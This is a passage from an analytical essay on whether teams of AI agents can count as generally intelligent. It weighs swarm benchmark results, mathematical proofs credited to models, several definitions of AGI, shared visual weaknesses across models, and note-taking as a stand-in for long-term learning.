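With K2.5, the swarm beat the ordinary single agent by 17.8 points, but a single agent could gain 14.3 of those points just by clearing its context when it grew too long, so most of the apparent benefit of teamwork didn't require a team. The swarm's remaining advantage persisted in the next model. By the figures in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the swarm solved 18% of the questions that the single agent would have missed, compared with 14% for K2.5. In Kim, Gu and colleagues' study, adding agents stopped helping once a single agent scored about 45%, and both models already scored well above that with a single agent.

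Each new model working alone also beat the previous model's swarm. K2.6 alone scored 83.2%, above the 78.4% that K2.5's swarm of a hundred agents had scored a few months earlier. Kimi K3, released in July, scored 90.4% alone without discarding anything from its million-token context window, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as K2.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the larger window.

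These figures partly support both sides. A particular team's advantage doesn't last long, but a team can keep a small lead over one agent that uses the same model, which is all the fourth premise requires. A proper test for K3 would compare its swarm with K3 alone. Moonshot hasn't abandoned teams. Its *Agent Swarm* page says the product now runs on K3, and K3 used more than 20 helpers at once to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events. A further-trained version, K3.1 Pro, followed in October (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

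Training an orchestrator to start helpers doesn't guarantee that it will use them well. In an outside test, *SwarmBench* (2026), K2.5 ran more helpers at once than any other model, but parallel work saved it no more time than it saved Claude Sonnet 4.6. K2.5's training also didn't update the helpers, so it didn't teach them to share discoveries or question one another's claims. Recorded team runs suggest that agents need training in those skills at least as much as in starting helpers.

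### Results credited to one model

Three mathematical results from autumn 2026 are each credited to one person or one model, which might seem to favour the sceptics. The most famous is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. As Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he had found a proof with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians have verified it with several proof checkers.

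"Working with Claude" could mean one agent or thousands, but the length of the proof suggests more than one. Claude's first formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about 460 output tokens for each line of the final text. At that rate, a single agent writing 50 tokens a second would need about five years to produce the proof's 17 million lines. This estimate is rough because Claude may have used a program to generate some of the lines.

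The other two results also come from Anthropic. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, alongside OpenAI's. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every operator in a broad class, acting on a space with infinitely many dimensions, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, as a rotation of ordinary space keeps its axis in place. The paper constructs an operator in this class that does not. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

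A result credited to one model may have come from many agents. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also came from one internal model, running as about 10,000 agents. A single agent could easily write five pages, but finding a short proof can take a very large search. None of the three results is therefore good evidence that one agent is enough or that a team was necessary.

Another announcement bears more directly on the value of a very large team. Williams reports that, on the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster said they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in a stronger form than OpenAI had. Two people had gone beyond what the 10,000 agents achieved, but they could study OpenAI's proof first and may have run many agents of their own.

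### One agent or many copies

Counting agents by their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, gives odd results. Someone could argue on that basis that the 10,000 agents were really one, because they all ran the same model. But two strangers using the same chatbot would then also be talking to one agent, even though neither conversation can affect the other. A single model can also contain specialised parts. K3 has 896 small networks called experts and uses 16 of them for each token, but nobody counts these as agents, because they learn together and none can write anything alone.

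If each separate context counts as an agent, the 10,000 copies are 10,000 agents. But a coding agent that clears its context and continues from its notes would then become a new agent each time. Evans and colleagues would put less weight on identity and more on roles. A courtroom needs a judge and a jury, whoever fills those positions, so one model could occupy several roles if it followed the rules of each.

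Researchers can test both budget claims without deciding how many agents a system contained, because they only need to measure how many tokens it used, how long it took and how good the result was.

The label matters more for the patchwork hypothesis, which requires the group to reach general ability before any of its members does. Since one agent can in theory take each member's turn, a team of copies can do nothing that its model can't, except finish sooner. If such a team reached general ability, anyone counting by weights would say that a single model had reached it first. Someone counting by contexts could call the team a patchwork, but only by setting a deadline that no copy could meet alone. A team whose members run different models or have different private data avoids this dispute, because it has several members either way.

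## Whether a capable team would be generally intelligent

The fifth premise is that a team of agents counts as generally intelligent if it succeeds at a broad enough range of tasks. Definitions of AGI differ on how broad that range must be and on how much an AI may rely on the software around it.

### Three definitions applied to a team

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities, such as mathematics, visual processing and speed, using a theory that psychologists built from a century of research on human test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored 0% on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things.

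A team could take these tests as easily as a single model. Hendrycks and colleagues say they aren't measuring the combined knowledge of all educated people, but this limits only how hard the tests are, not what kind of system can take them. Their definition is a bigger obstacle for a team because it requires the ability itself and excludes ways of working around its absence, which they call "capability contortions". One of their examples is a model that searches for facts because it can't reliably recall them. A team that answered memory questions from a shared database might pass the tests without satisfying the definition.

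*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging the ten scores into a total lets great strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a score of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's newer framework, which compares an AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The framework reports the percentage of these adults the AI outperforms in each of ten faculties, including perception, learning and social cognition. An AI above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and one in the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

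A team can qualify most easily under this framework, because the framework measures what a system achieves, regardless of how. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, and note that modern systems may call other AI systems. Testers would give the human participants the same tools and measure the team's percentile on each faculty.

Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who also worked on that framework, uses a lower bar that he calls minimal AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes this as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The agent must first pass a broad set of tests, and then people with full access to the system must spend months looking for weak points without finding any.

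This test allows for a team, provided the testers treat it as one system. With full access, they could look up what each agent does badly and write tasks that need those skills. Legg asks only for typical human performance, but he allows no exceptions. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an earlier interview with Patel, he said he would want to be sure that the machine "didn't have a gap".

### Different gaps and shared gaps

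Tomašev and colleagues describe a patchwork AGI in which agents pass each task to whichever of them is most skilled at it. Suppose three agents take tests of four skills, and a score of 50 matches the median adult.

| | Writing | Mathematics | Vision | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Agent B | 70 | 30 | 75 | 65 |
| Agent C | 40 | 85 | 60 | 30 |
| Best member | 90 | 85 | 75 | 65 |

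Every agent is below the median on at least one skill, but a team that assigns each skill to its best member is above the median on all four. If B scored only 25 on vision and C only 15, the team's best vision score would fall to 25. The average of its best scores would still be 66, so the team would pass a test based on the average but fail one that required a passing score on every skill.

Three copies of one model would have identical rows, so picking the best copy would gain nothing. The copies could still work in parallel or check one another, but they would all start with the same gaps.

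Even a team with no shared gap can do badly on tasks that combine skills. To check the total on a photographed restaurant bill, the original Agent B would read the prices and Agent C would add them up. If B misreads one price, C's correct addition gives a wrong total. Burnell and colleagues include two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, that draw on several of the others. The agents would have to take the tests for these two faculties as a team, because nobody can work out the team's result from its members' separate scores.

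### What Humanity's First Exam found

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer easy questions every time. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. The exam has 136 such questions, each with three close variants, and 18 models answered all 544 prompts six times without tools.

The five best models were right about 97% of the time on a single try. To measure consistency, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. The five models averaged 86%, compared with the 61% or so expected if each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right. The average was higher because their mistakes were concentrated on a few prompts, which also makes those mistakes harder to repair.

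Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall in consistency came from prompts that a model never got right, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes got right. Repetition can help only with the second kind. A vote over five answers is right 96% of the time if the model is right five times in six, but less than 4% of the time if it is right only once in six.

The best model made almost no errors that more tries could fix. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try, and at least one of four tries was right 97.9% of the time. Even a perfect checker choosing among four copies' answers would therefore have raised its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The same method would have raised the accuracy of the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from 68.7% to 83.6%.

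Mixing models might do more, but different models often failed on the same version of a question. On one question about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. GPT-6.2 Astra came first or tied for first in all four broad categories of question, so a team that picked the best model for each category could have used it every time.

Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, most often about positions and directions or the number of objects. More reasoning did little to prevent them. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its consistency score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision. This suggests reading another agent's reasoning wouldn't help much either if both agents had misread the picture. A tool that enlarged part of the image might help, but a single agent could use it too.

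These failures don't show that the best models see worse than a typical adult. People who tried the original questions once, without a calculator, were right 91% of the time, but the researchers had removed any question that more than one of four people missed. The researchers also didn't test whether a person could give 16 right answers in a row. They chose questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so models should fail less often on everyday questions. The best models might therefore do well on these questions in Burnell and colleagues' comparison with people. Under Legg's test, an easy question that a model fails every time would still count as a weak point.

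### How far the gaps overlap

*HumanSightBench* (2026), a harder test of 21 visual abilities, shows some gaps that all the models tested share and others that only some have. Eight models answered 2,876 questions three times each. For 16% of the questions, and 62% of those on counting, no model gave a correct answer in any attempt, so no method of choosing among their answers could have produced a correct one.

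The researchers then added GPT-6 Astra, which may have solved some of them. It alone had the best score on 11 of the 21 abilities, while Qwen-3.8-Max led on five and Seed-Evolving on two. A team that used the best model for each ability could therefore beat any single model. The team would still have serious gaps, because the best score for recognising text in images was only 45%.

Current models aren't weak at every visual task. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 86% of questions that depend on judging distances, such as how many objects are near a given object, compared with 71% for people. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different sets of questions, but it suggests that the shared gap is in particular visual skills, such as counting overlapping objects. A team would need to find out which ones.

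### Notes in place of learning

Current models may also share a weakness in long-term learning. An employee who learns a new balance-sheet format on Monday will still use it on Friday. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so an agent that starts with an empty context window on Friday can use the format only if someone describes it or the agent reads a note about it.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long contexts and searchable records don't make up for this. They say long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated information. In their view, searching a database finds stored facts but doesn't replace a memory that changes with experience. One possible solution they suggest is an add-on that keeps adjusting the model's weights. They report no experiment comparing these methods.

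The best evidence against the claim about days and weeks is the 11-day run on Fermat's Last Theorem, in which the shared graph replaced the agents' own memory. The graph also had an advantage over human memory, since every agent could use a new theorem as soon as one of them proved it.

What the software saves can also greatly affect performance within a single task. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The model was the same, so it could learn these games without changing its weights. But remembering a game while playing it is much easier than getting better at a job over several years.

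The evidence is weaker for skills that are hard to put into words. In Epoch AI's work study, a model given many examples of the house style still made a chart too crowded to read. Extra reasoning also has little effect on visual questions, which suggests that written advice won't teach a model to count overlapping keys.

Notes also pile up. An agent that writes 20 notes of 100 tokens every working day will have about 2.5 million tokens after five years, more than most current models can read at once. The agent then has to search its notes, and it may not search for a lesson if nothing in its context indicates that the lesson exists. A person who has made a mistake before often recognises the situation without looking anything up.

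Legg told Patel that models could learn quickly within their context window and slowly through training, but lacked the system in between that lets a person hear a name and remember it the next day. He expected that fixing this would require developers to change how they build models. Today's agents, which came after that interview, can store a name in their notes, but they may still lack the ability he described to integrate information over a lifetime and see deeper patterns.

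Notes therefore seem able to replace much of the learning of facts and explicit procedures, but not yet the gradual improvement of perception or judgment. A good test would give a team the same kind of work for several months, without changing the model or the harness, and measure whether it made fewer mistakes as the months passed. Burnell and colleagues would accept an improvement that came entirely from notes, because they ask only how well a system keeps track of information. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call it another workaround.

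### Who deserves the credit

A sceptic can object that a team's success should be credited to the people who designed it. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of testing whole systems. They compare it to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. On ARC-AGI-3, changing only the software raised the score by 37 points. The team that built the C compiler also depended on Carlini's tests and on his idea of using GCC to divide the work.

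Defenders can reply that human institutions also draw on more knowledge than any one member has. Tomašev and colleagues point to research institutes, which solve problems that span too many fields for any one scholar, and to markets, where prices combine information that no one trader has. Part of these groups' ability comes from their rules and customs. Ngo makes this point in *AGIs as collectives* with the example of a debate whose structure makes it easier to judge the participants' claims. Most people would say that an airline can run flights, even though its founders wrote the procedures and no employee could do every job.

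An airline is an imperfect comparison for current teams of agents because its employees are already generally intelligent. They can notice when a procedure doesn't fit a new situation and change it, and they train their replacements. In the largest agent projects, people did much of this work. Carlini kept improving the tests, and OpenAI's staff carried insights between groups of agents working on Navier–Stokes.

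Institutions also deal with shared gaps differently than a team of copies would. No doctor can see a broken bone through skin, and hiring more doctors doesn't help. Hospitals use X-ray machines, which other people invented and built. A team of agents could likewise make up for poor counting with a program that counts objects in images. If the agents noticed the weakness and wrote the program themselves, the sceptic's objection would be much weaker.

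Testers could check for this by freezing the harness before anyone sees the tasks. The agents could still write tools, change their roles and keep notes, but people couldn't adjust anything for them. If the team still did well across all ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list, its designers would deserve little credit for each answer. If people had to build new tests or reorganise the agents for every new kind of work, the general ability would belong to the people and the agents together.
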